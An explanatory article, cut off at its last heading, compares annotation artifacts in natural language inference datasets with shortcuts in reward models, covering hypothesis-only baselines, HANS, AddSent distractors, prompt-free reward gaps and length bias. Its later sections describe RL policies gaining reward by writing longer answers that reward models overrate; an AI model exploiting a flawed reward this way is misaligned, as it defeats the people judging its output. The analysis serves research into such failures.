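# What dataset debiasing in natural language inference teaches about training reward models

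## What are natural language inference, reward models and dataset bias?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one piece of text, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. Reward modelling is the task of predicting which of two answers to a request people will prefer. Both usually use supervised learning, in which people label many examples and a neural network learns to reproduce the labels. The network can learn any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns unrelated to inference or to the quality of an answer. These unrelated patterns are loosely called dataset bias.

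From 2018 on, researchers documented dataset bias in NLI and spent several years developing methods to reduce it. Reward models have a similar problem, and its best-known form is bias related to answer length. The NLI classifiers of those years are obsolete, but the record of which methods people tried, which ones worked and what drawbacks they had may still be useful.

### Natural language inference

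The usual first example comes from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field", which is paired with three hypotheses.

- "There are animals outdoors." This is an entailment, because it must be true if the caption is.
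- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This is neutral. The caption leaves open both the age of the dogs and the reason they run.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch." This is a contradiction, since the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

The third label depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they refer to the same boat and are neutral if they refer to different boats. Earlier datasets often didn't specify which reading to use. Bowman and colleagues settled this for most pairs by tying both sentences to a single photo.

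The researchers built the corpus by hiring about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. This gave 570,152 pairs, spread evenly over the three labels. The new captions averaged 8.3 words or punctuation marks, against 14.1 for the premises. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers chose a label without knowing the author's, and a label became the "gold" one if at least three of the five people agreed. Individual labels matched the gold label 89% of the time. The researchers set aside 10,000 pairs for development and 10,000 for testing, and no caption occurs in more than one part of the data.

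SNLI's captions describe concrete, visible scenes, so the dataset contains little about time, belief or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI to broaden this coverage, with 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. The collection method hardly changed. A worker read a line of text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data, so MultiNLI has two test sets, a "matched" one from those five genres and a "mismatched" one from the other five. The paper's best classifier trained on MultiNLI alone was almost as accurate on the mismatched set (72.1%) as on the matched set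 (72.3%).

In both corpora, workers received a premise and a label, then wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, call such datasets "elicited", as opposed to "judged" datasets, in which people label existing sentence pairs.

### Reward models

After pretraining, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, let alone in a way people like. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to change that. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train the language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

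A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its backbone is a pretrained language model. In the standard design, developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that computes the number from the network's internal state at the end of the response. The training data are preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The marks come from human annotators, a language model prompted to act as a judge, or both, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes.

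*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using a recipe that many later projects followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine model outputs for each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs to compare. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Two contractors who ranked the same outputs agreed on 72.6% of comparisons.

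The loss function rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_c$ and $y_r$ be the chosen and the rejected response. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that people prefer $y_c$ to

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

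and the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. The gap is 1, the predicted probability is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is about 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the gap would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If training widens the gap from 1 to 3, the loss falls to 0.05. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $\sigma(\text{gap}) - 1$, so a pair in the wrong order (slope −0.73 at a gap of −1) changes the network's weights more than a pair in the right order (slope −0.27 at a gap of 1).

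Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same loss as 2 and 1. Only the difference enters the formula, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, so a raw score has no meaning by itself. For InstructGPT, the developers shifted the scale before the next stage so that answers written by the contractors had an average score of zero. The same treatise warns against reading too much psychology into the formula. The formula is useful because it gives a simple loss, but it leaves out much of what makes people's preferences vary.

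The method is old for this field but still widely used. Lambert writes in the September 2026 version of his book that most preference tuning uses Bradley-Terry models, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls their loss the default objective for pairwise preference data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chat characters in a production system, uses two reward models built on a 70-billion-parameter backbone. One compares the two responses and picks the better one. The other, trained with the loss above, scores each response separately, and its scores guide the training of the chat model. But RLHF is no longer the only way to train a model after pretraining. For mathematics or code, developers can often check an answer directly and reward the language model when it is correct.

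The loss needs two responses, but the trained model can score one alone, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) points out. This makes two uses possible. The first is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a typical set-up, in which each of 20 reward models selects one of 16 answers per prompt.

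Reinforcement learning does change the language model. The model writes an answer, the reward model's score serves as the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the case of InstructGPT, the quantity to maximize was, apart from an optional term for pretraining data,

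$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the original model would hardly ever have written has to earn a higher score to be worth producing. In both uses, the language model that writes the answers goes by the name of policy.

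Reward models also have fixed test sets. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the domains, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the good one the highest score. Random guessing would pass a quarter of the time. The sixth domain covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

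### Artifacts, shortcuts and kinds of test

An SNLI worker who has to write a false sentence about a caption can negate something in it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, which a worker contradicted with "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Enough workers did the same that words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of the contradiction label. Gururangan and colleagues call this kind of pattern an annotation artifact, meaning that it comes from how people made the dataset and predicts the label without being a reason for it. The sentence about the sticks does contradict its premise. The problem is that negation and contradiction occur together across the dataset far more often than the meaning of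 the words requires.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a pattern. Here the rule would be "if the hypothesis contains a negation, answer contradiction", which does not use the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple classifier could label about 67% of SNLI correctly from the hypotheses alone.

Whether anyone notices a shortcut depends on the test data. In-distribution data, such as an ordinary test set, come from the same source as the training data. The same pool of people wrote the SNLI training and test sets under the same instructions, so the negation rule helps on both. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source or are built so that the patterns in the training data no longer hold. For example, the premise "The shop is closed" entails the hypothesis "The shop is not open", but the negation rule labels the pair a contradiction. A challenge set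 is a test set made up of cases like this one, where a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer.

A model that relies on a shortcut can still do well on text from a new source. MultiNLI's mismatched test set is out-of-distribution in genre, but the workers who wrote its hypotheses had much the same task as those who wrote the training hypotheses. Writing habits that the task encourages can therefore appear in both sets, even when the genre changes from travel guides to letters.

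The corresponding rule for preferences is that the longer answer wins. Suppose someone asks which planet is the largest. One response is "Jupiter." The other adds a paragraph on Jupiter's diameter and moons, and the annotator chooses it. If such choices are common in the data, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring longer text higher. The rule will often be right on in-distribution pairs. A challenge set would instead pair the one-word answer with a fluent paragraph arguing for Saturn. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found that reward models trained on two sets of human preferences relied too much on length when scoring new pairs.

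Length is a less clear example of an artifact than negation. A "not" in the hypothesis is never by itself a reason for contradiction, but a longer answer may be better because it contains more. In the Jupiter example, the annotator may have wanted the detail in the paragraph or may just have been impressed by its length, and the pair would get the same label in both cases.

### The two tasks side by side

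The parts of the two tasks correspond fairly well until one comes to what happens after training.

| | Natural language inference | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Text that sets the terms | Premise | Prompt |
| Text under judgment | Hypothesis | Response |
| Label | One of three: entailment, neutral, contradiction | Choice between two responses |
| Usual order of work | Worker receives a label, then writes the hypothesis | Model writes the responses, then an annotator chooses |
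| Output | A probability for each label | One score per response |
| What the trained model meets | A fixed test set | A policy that seeks high scores |

SNLI and MultiNLI are what Poliak and colleagues call elicited datasets, while preference data of the InstructGPT kind are closer to what they call judged, because the text exists before anyone labels it. Workers can apply a definition of entailment, with some disagreement about borderline cases. For preference they have guidelines at most, and they may weigh accuracy, tone and completeness differently without any of them making a mistake. Agreement is 89% for SNLI and 72.6% for InstructGPT, which fits this difference, but the figures are not directly comparable. The SNLI figure compares individuals with a majority that may include them, and the InstructGPT figure compares individuals with each other.

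An NLI classifier also labels a single premise and hypothesis, while the Bradley-Terry loss compares the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Anything that contributes equally to both scores, including the prompt's own contribution, cancels out.

The last row of the table has no counterpart in the NLI work. The sentences in the SNLI test set existed before the classifier and stay the same whatever the classifier predicts. A policy, however, writes new text, and reinforcement learning leads it to write more and more of whatever the reward model scores highly. Given these similarities and differences, which NLI findings should a builder of reward models expect to see again?

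## How were shortcuts found in inference and question-answering datasets?

Researchers found shortcuts in two main ways. They hid part of the input and checked whether a classifier could still predict the right label, or they wrote test cases on which a suspected shortcut would fail.

### Guessing the label without the premise

An NLI label describes the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than always guessing the most common label. This kind of classifier is called a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber describe a four-step test that uses one in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019).

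1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Delete the rest from every training and test example.
3. Train a fresh model on what is left of the training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test examples.

The third step is easy to skip, but it matters. A model trained on premise-hypothesis pairs has not been trained on hypotheses alone, so its mistakes on them would reveal little about the data.

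Gururangan and colleagues ran the test with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label. The change of genre between the two MultiNLI sets made little difference, as one would expect, since both came from the same writing task.

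More powerful classifiers did only slightly better on SNLI. Poliak and colleagues reached 69.0% with a recurrent neural network, and Feng and colleagues reached 70.1% with the pretrained model BERT. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) reports 69.4% for a later pretrained model, ELECTRA-small, which scored 88.3% when given both sentences. A classifier probably can't predict much more than 70% of the labels from the hypothesis alone, and one that ignores most of the word order can predict nearly that many.

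### Words and lengths that predict the label

To see which words fastText could have used, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word $w$ and each label $l$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,l) = \log \frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}.$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if a word and a label occur together as often as chance would predict. Suppose a word appears in 1% of hypotheses and a third of all pairs are contradictions. By chance, 0.33% of pairs would be contradictions containing the word. If the actual figure is 0.9%, the PMI is log 2.7, or about 1.

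The results seem to reflect how people write when they are working quickly. For entailments, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar and "outdoors" for a beach. For neutral hypotheses, they added a plausible detail ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or a reason, often as a purpose clause. For contradictions, they used negation or an activity, such as sleeping, that rules out almost anything else a person in a photo might be doing. "Cat" also predicts contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

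The instructions given to SNLI workers may have encouraged some of this. Their example about two dogs in a field changes the dogs to "animals outdoors" for the entailment and adds "to catch a stick" for the neutral case.

The five words most strongly associated with contradiction each appear in only 0.1% to 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, so fastText must have combined many small clues. A few phrases, however, predict the label almost perfectly. In a reanalysis, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labeled a contradiction.

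Length, the best-known bias of reward models, was also a shortcut in SNLI. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Entailments may be shorter partly because workers wrote them by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other pairs.

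Poliak and colleagues extended the test to ten datasets. These included elicited and judged datasets as well as "recast" ones, which researchers had converted automatically from data for other language tasks.

| Dataset | Type | Most common label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | Elicited | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SciTail | Judged | 60.0 | 66.6 |
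| JOCI | Judged | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SICK | Judged | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Judged | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SPR | Recast | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | Recast | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| DPR | Recast | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its gains were large on both elicited datasets and at most seven points on the judged ones. Preference data resemble judged data more than elicited data, so the 35-point gain on SNLI is a poor guide to the result of a similar test on preference data. But Poliak and colleagues saw no general rule linking a dataset's type to its score. For example, SPR is a recast dataset rather than an elicited one, yet the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result on it, 80.6%.

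World knowledge may explain some of that. One SPR hypothesis is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which most people would guess to be true without reading the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that a model may legitimately use such knowledge, but NLI is supposed to test inference from a premise.

### Do models that see both sentences use the shortcut?

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into an "easy" subset, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a "hard" subset containing the rest. They then trained three of the best NLI models of the time on full pairs. The strongest, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy subset and 72.7% on the hard one. On MultiNLI's matched set, it scored 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%.

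Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models relied heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress. The gap of 21 points on SNLI does suggest some reliance. But fastText scores zero on the hard subset by construction, so a model that gets 72.7% there must be using the premise in some way. Hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons, such as doubtful labels. (Removing the easy examples from the training data is an obvious next step, though Gururangan and colleagues warned that this could create new artifacts.)

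A more direct check is to change the premise and see whether the model's answer changes. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had solved, kept each hypothesis, and rewrote the premise by hand so that a different label became correct. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, a caption about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries the girl through the Sahara, so the correct label becomes entailment.

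They made 50 such edits for each of the six possible changes of label and used them to test RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, after training it on ordinary SNLI. It answered about 73% of the edited examples correctly on average. A model that ignored the premise would have repeated its old answer and got almost all of them wrong. A word-counting model that saw both sentences got 16% right.

Srikanth and Rudinger read a high partial-input score as a warning that a model could be ignoring the premise, not as proof that it does. Their results still suggest that a model may rely partly on shortcuts in the hypothesis. RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary test set but only 42% on neutral pairs that had been edited into entailments. Perhaps the model still labeled these hypotheses neutral because they contained the sort of detail that workers added to neutral examples, even though the premise now confirmed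 that detail.

### Questions without passages, and passages with distractors

In reading comprehension, a model answers a question about a passage, so researchers can look for shortcuts by withholding either one. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested models on five datasets this way, randomizing the withheld part instead of deleting it. For the passage-only test, they gave each passage a random question but kept the original answer. For the question-only test, they randomized the passage, and where the answer had to come from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers through gibberish.

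On some datasets, models could answer many questions without the full input. The Children's Book Test presents 20 sentences from a story and removes a word from the next one. When the missing word was a verb, a model without a usable story got 55.7% right, while the same kind of model with the story got 52.5%. In Who-did-What, a model reads a passage and supplies a name missing from a news sentence. Models got 52.2% right with only the passage and 67.0% with both the passage and the sentence. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that models had memorized facts about the people in the news.

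Kaushik and Lipton found much less evidence of shortcuts in the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). It contains over 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. The usual measure is F1, which gives partial credit for overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The model they tested scored 79.1 with both the question and the paragraph, 14.8 with the paragraph alone and 4.0 with the question alone.

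Yet a year earlier, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had shown that models trained on SQuAD were easy to fool. Their main method, AddSent, adds a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph:

1. Change the question by replacing words with their opposites, and names or numbers with similar ones.
2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the correct one.
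3. Combine the two into a statement.
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any statement that conflicts with the correct answer.

In one example, the question is which city Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880, and the answer is Prague. The distractor is a sentence about Tadakatsu moving to the city of Chicago in 1881. It isn't about Tesla, but it shares most of its words with the question.

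AddSent lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. It tries up to five versions of each distractor sentence and keeps the one that hurts the model most, which exaggerates the effect somewhat. The same selection lowered the human score from 92.6 to 79.5. With one distractor chosen at random, people scored 89.2, while all sixteen models still lost at least 20 points. In 96.6% of the failures that Jia and Liang analysed, the model had taken its answer from the distractor. The models had apparently learned to look for text that resembled the question, without checking that it was about the same person or event.

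Retraining on distractors helped one model much less when the test distractors differed from those in training. Retraining raised its score on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used a different set of false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 without retraining. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers used in training.

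### Shortcuts that need both parts of the input

SQuAD had passed the partial-input test because word matching needs both the question and the passage. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI to show that a low partial-input score can be misleading. They copied each example three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, since every hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, but a model that sees both parts can get everything right by reading the label from the premise. A premise-only test would detect this shortcut, so they also designed a version in which the label can be determined only by combining a code word in the premise with another in the hypothesis.

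Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI itself. Giving BERT the last noun of the premise along with the hypothesis raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had got wrong with the hypothesis alone. They call the extra noun useless to a human reader. This is convincing for "camera", which helped the model classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction (people who look at cameras usually smile), but less so for "train" with "A boy is playing with toys", because a train may well be a toy.

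*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the best-known test for shortcuts of this kind, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). HANS tests whether models rely on three rules that predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats part of the premise. The lexical overlap rule applies if the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. The subsequence rule requires those words to be adjacent and in the same order in the premise, and the constituent rule also requires them to form a complete grammatical unit there.

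| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT's accuracy when the rule is right | BERT's accuracy when the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

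For each of the three rules, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. The resulting dataset, HANS, has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction were often hard to tell apart in these sentences. A model trained on MultiNLI chooses among three labels, so its neutral and contradiction answers both count as non-entailment, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

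BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, it predicted "entailment" almost every time, so its average accuracy over the six parts, about 55%, reflects a very consistent rule even though it looks like guessing. Its accuracy was zero when a template swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Difficulty doesn't explain this pattern, since crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and were about equally accurate on both labels, and three linguists averaged 97%.

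Training on MultiNLI did little to steer BERT away from the lexical overlap rule, which is right for 2,158 training examples and wrong for 261. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model can classify them correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%.

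They then left some templates out of the added data to test whether BERT would generalize to them. BERT did well on several of these but scored zero on passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis, probably because all the passives in the added data were non-entailments. BERT is long obsolete, but later work on debiasing often used HANS to measure success.

### NLI data written by language models

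Artifacts came from the habits of hurried workers, but hypotheses written by language models can give away the label even more often. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had each write new hypotheses for a third of the training captions. BERT trained on the hypotheses alone reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses for the same captions.

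The language models repeated themselves far more than people did. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for training. In the longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier given only ten chosen words scored above 60% on each model's data, while on SNLI such a classifier did barely better than always giving the most common label. Some of the words that helped predict the label, such as "There" and "couch", came from the examples in the instructions.

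The patterns in the language models' hypotheses also resembled those in human-written ones. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI itself. The models' hypotheses shared few words with the originals, and Proebsting and Poliak found different content when they read through thousands of them. This is evidence against copying, although SNLI was probably in the models' training data.

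All three models date from 2023 and their output was unfiltered, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models or more careful procedures. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a more recent dataset on Southeast Asian culture, did much better. Two 27-billion-parameter models had F1 scores of 21 to 29 when they saw only the hypothesis, below the 33.3 expected from guessing, and 77 to 88 when they saw both sentences. This evidence is weaker if the models had not first trained on hypotheses from the dataset. Without that training, a large model might answer "neutral" most of the time when the premise is missing, and so score below chance even if the data contained a pattern that a trained classifier could learn.

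## Do preference datasets contain the same kind of shortcut?

Preference datasets do contain this kind of shortcut, but it is hard to say how large the problem is. The counterpart of the hypothesis-only test is to hide the prompt and see whether a reward model can still tell the chosen response from the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss allows a model to learn this. Two training examples rarely contain the same pair of responses, so the model can lower its loss by judging the responses alone, without learning how the better response depends on the prompt.

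### Swapping the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, checked whether this happens in practice. They tested a published reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of its training datasets. For each preference pair, they computed the gap between the chosen and the rejected score, first with the real prompt and then with prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps with random prompts were close to the original ones.

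This test changes the input of a trained model, so it shows what that model uses, whereas a hypothesis-only baseline shows how well labels can be predicted from part of the input. It is closer to Srikanth and Rudinger's test with rewritten premises, but each of their new premises made a different label correct. With a random prompt, it is rare for either response to be correct. If the new prompt asks how to boil an egg, a good and a bad answer about Jupiter are equally useless, and it isn't obvious what the gap between their scores should be.

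Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They copied half of the pairs in SHP, a public preference dataset, keeping the two responses but reversing the label and adding an instruction to the prompt. The instruction was to give the shortest possible response if the chosen response had been the longer one, and the longest possible response otherwise. A model that uses the instruction can fit both the original and the copy. But a reward model with a 1-billion-parameter backbone, trained in the usual way on this mixture of originals and copies, scored 46.4% on RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2, compared with 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone. The conflicting copies had apparently made it favor the originally rejected responses, whatever the prompt.

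### Dividing the gap in two

Mao and colleagues also tried to measure how much of a score gap comes from the responses alone. Write $\Delta r(x)$ for the gap between two given responses when the prompt is $x$. They assume that it is a sum,

$$\Delta r(x) = \Delta r_{\text{related}}(x) + \Delta r_{\text{free}},$$

in which the prompt-free part is the same for every prompt. They then choose the prompt-free part so that

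$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_{\text{free}})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In words, they subtract whatever amount makes the model indifferent between the two responses on average over prompts. What remains is the prompt-related part.

Scores for different prompts have no common scale, so a simple average of the raw gaps can be misleading. In one counterexample, one response scores a million points higher than the other on 0.1% of prompts and one point lower on the rest. Its average score is far higher, although the other response is better on 99.9% of prompts.

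The left side of the equation falls steadily as the prompt-free part rises, so a binary search can find the solution.

1. Start with an interval that runs from the most negative gap the model can produce to the most positive.
2. Try the midpoint as the prompt-free part and compute the average.
3. If the average is above one half, the midpoint is too low, so discard the lower half of the interval. Otherwise discard the upper half.
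4. Repeat until the interval is as narrow as required.

Suppose the gap is 3 with the real prompt and 1 with every random prompt, and the real prompt gets half the total weight. The search ends at 2, because σ(1) and σ(−1) average one half. Two of the gap's three points are then prompt-free and one is prompt-related.

The result depends on those weights. In theory, each prompt should be weighted by how likely it was to produce the two responses, which researchers can compute if they have the language model that wrote them. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the real prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the random ones. In this example, the prompt-free part would be the whole gap of 3 if the real prompt got all the weight, and about 1 if it got almost none. The split is therefore partly a convention. The assumption that the two parts add up may also be wrong, which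 Mao and colleagues give as their reason for not using the prompt-related part as a score.

They use the split to order the training data instead. At each step, they compute the prompt-free gap of sampled pairs under the current model, train on those below a threshold and put the others back for later, up to a limited number of times. The threshold is a running average of the boundary between two clusters of gaps. When a pair's prompt-free gap is negative, the responses alone point to the wrong choice, so training on that pair should weaken a prejudice or teach the model something about the prompt.

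On a version of SHP in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs, the new order raised the average RewardBench score from 50.6% to 55.8%. With 300,000 pairs from a more varied collection, the score rose from 72% to 82% for one backbone and from 66% to 75% for another. This suggests that ordinary training makes the model rely too much on the responses, but the method also changes how often the model trains on each pair, and that could explain some of the gain.

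### What a response can reveal by itself

Entailment should not be predictable from the hypothesis alone, so a hypothesis-only classifier that does well is probably using artifacts. But part of what a response-only model learns from preference data is legitimate, because a response can be clear, fluent or harmful on its own. An answer that calls Saturn the largest planet is wrong whatever the question was, and annotators have good reason to reject garbled text without looking at the prompt.

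Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They divide what shapes a response into the intention behind the prompt and "context-free" artifacts, and they want the reward to follow the intention. To measure this, they trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. A smaller error should mean a more on-topic response. But the error distinguished chosen from rejected responses with only about 50% accuracy in a sample of 300 pairs. They interpret this as a sign that their measure captures something preference labels lack. It also suggests that both responses in a pair are usually on topic, so people choose between them for other reasons.

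Their method also has trouble with refusals. "I can't help with that" may be the best response to a request for a poison recipe, yet it contains little that is specific to the request. Lu and colleagues therefore turn off their correction when the chosen response looks much more off-topic than the rejected one.

Some shortcuts depend on the prompt. For example, a reward model that favours agreement with the user's opinion must use the prompt to identify that opinion. A response-only test would miss this shortcut, just as the hypothesis-only test misses the word-overlap rule that HANS exposes.

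Suppose a response-only model orders 65% of pairs correctly, 15 points better than guessing. It could have gained those 15 points by recognizing factual errors, counting words, or both, so the score doesn't directly measure bias. A high score is a reason to look for specific shortcuts, and length is the one researchers have studied most.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied response length in three preference datasets, using 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. The first, WebGPT, contains human judgments of answers to open-ended questions. The second, Stack, contains technical answers ranked by votes. In the third, RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, with instructions to make one worse.

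In each dataset, the chosen response was the longer one only slightly more than half the time, but the reward models' scores still correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on each reward model and grouped its outputs into length ranges of 20 tokens (word pieces). Within each group, they compared rewards before and after training to measure how much of the improvement did not come from writing more.

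| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of a policy trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of a policy trained only to reach a target length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The win rates in the last two rows are against the policy before reinforcement learning, as judged by language models. A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned reward models.

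The judges may favour long answers too, but this can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the original policy gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original policy ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive. They accept that rewarding length may be legitimate when it brings more information, but they object that the reward models had learned little else. Balancing the data by length was not a simple fix, since it lowered accuracy on all three datasets and left the correlation on RLCD at 0.62.

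### What reward models memorize

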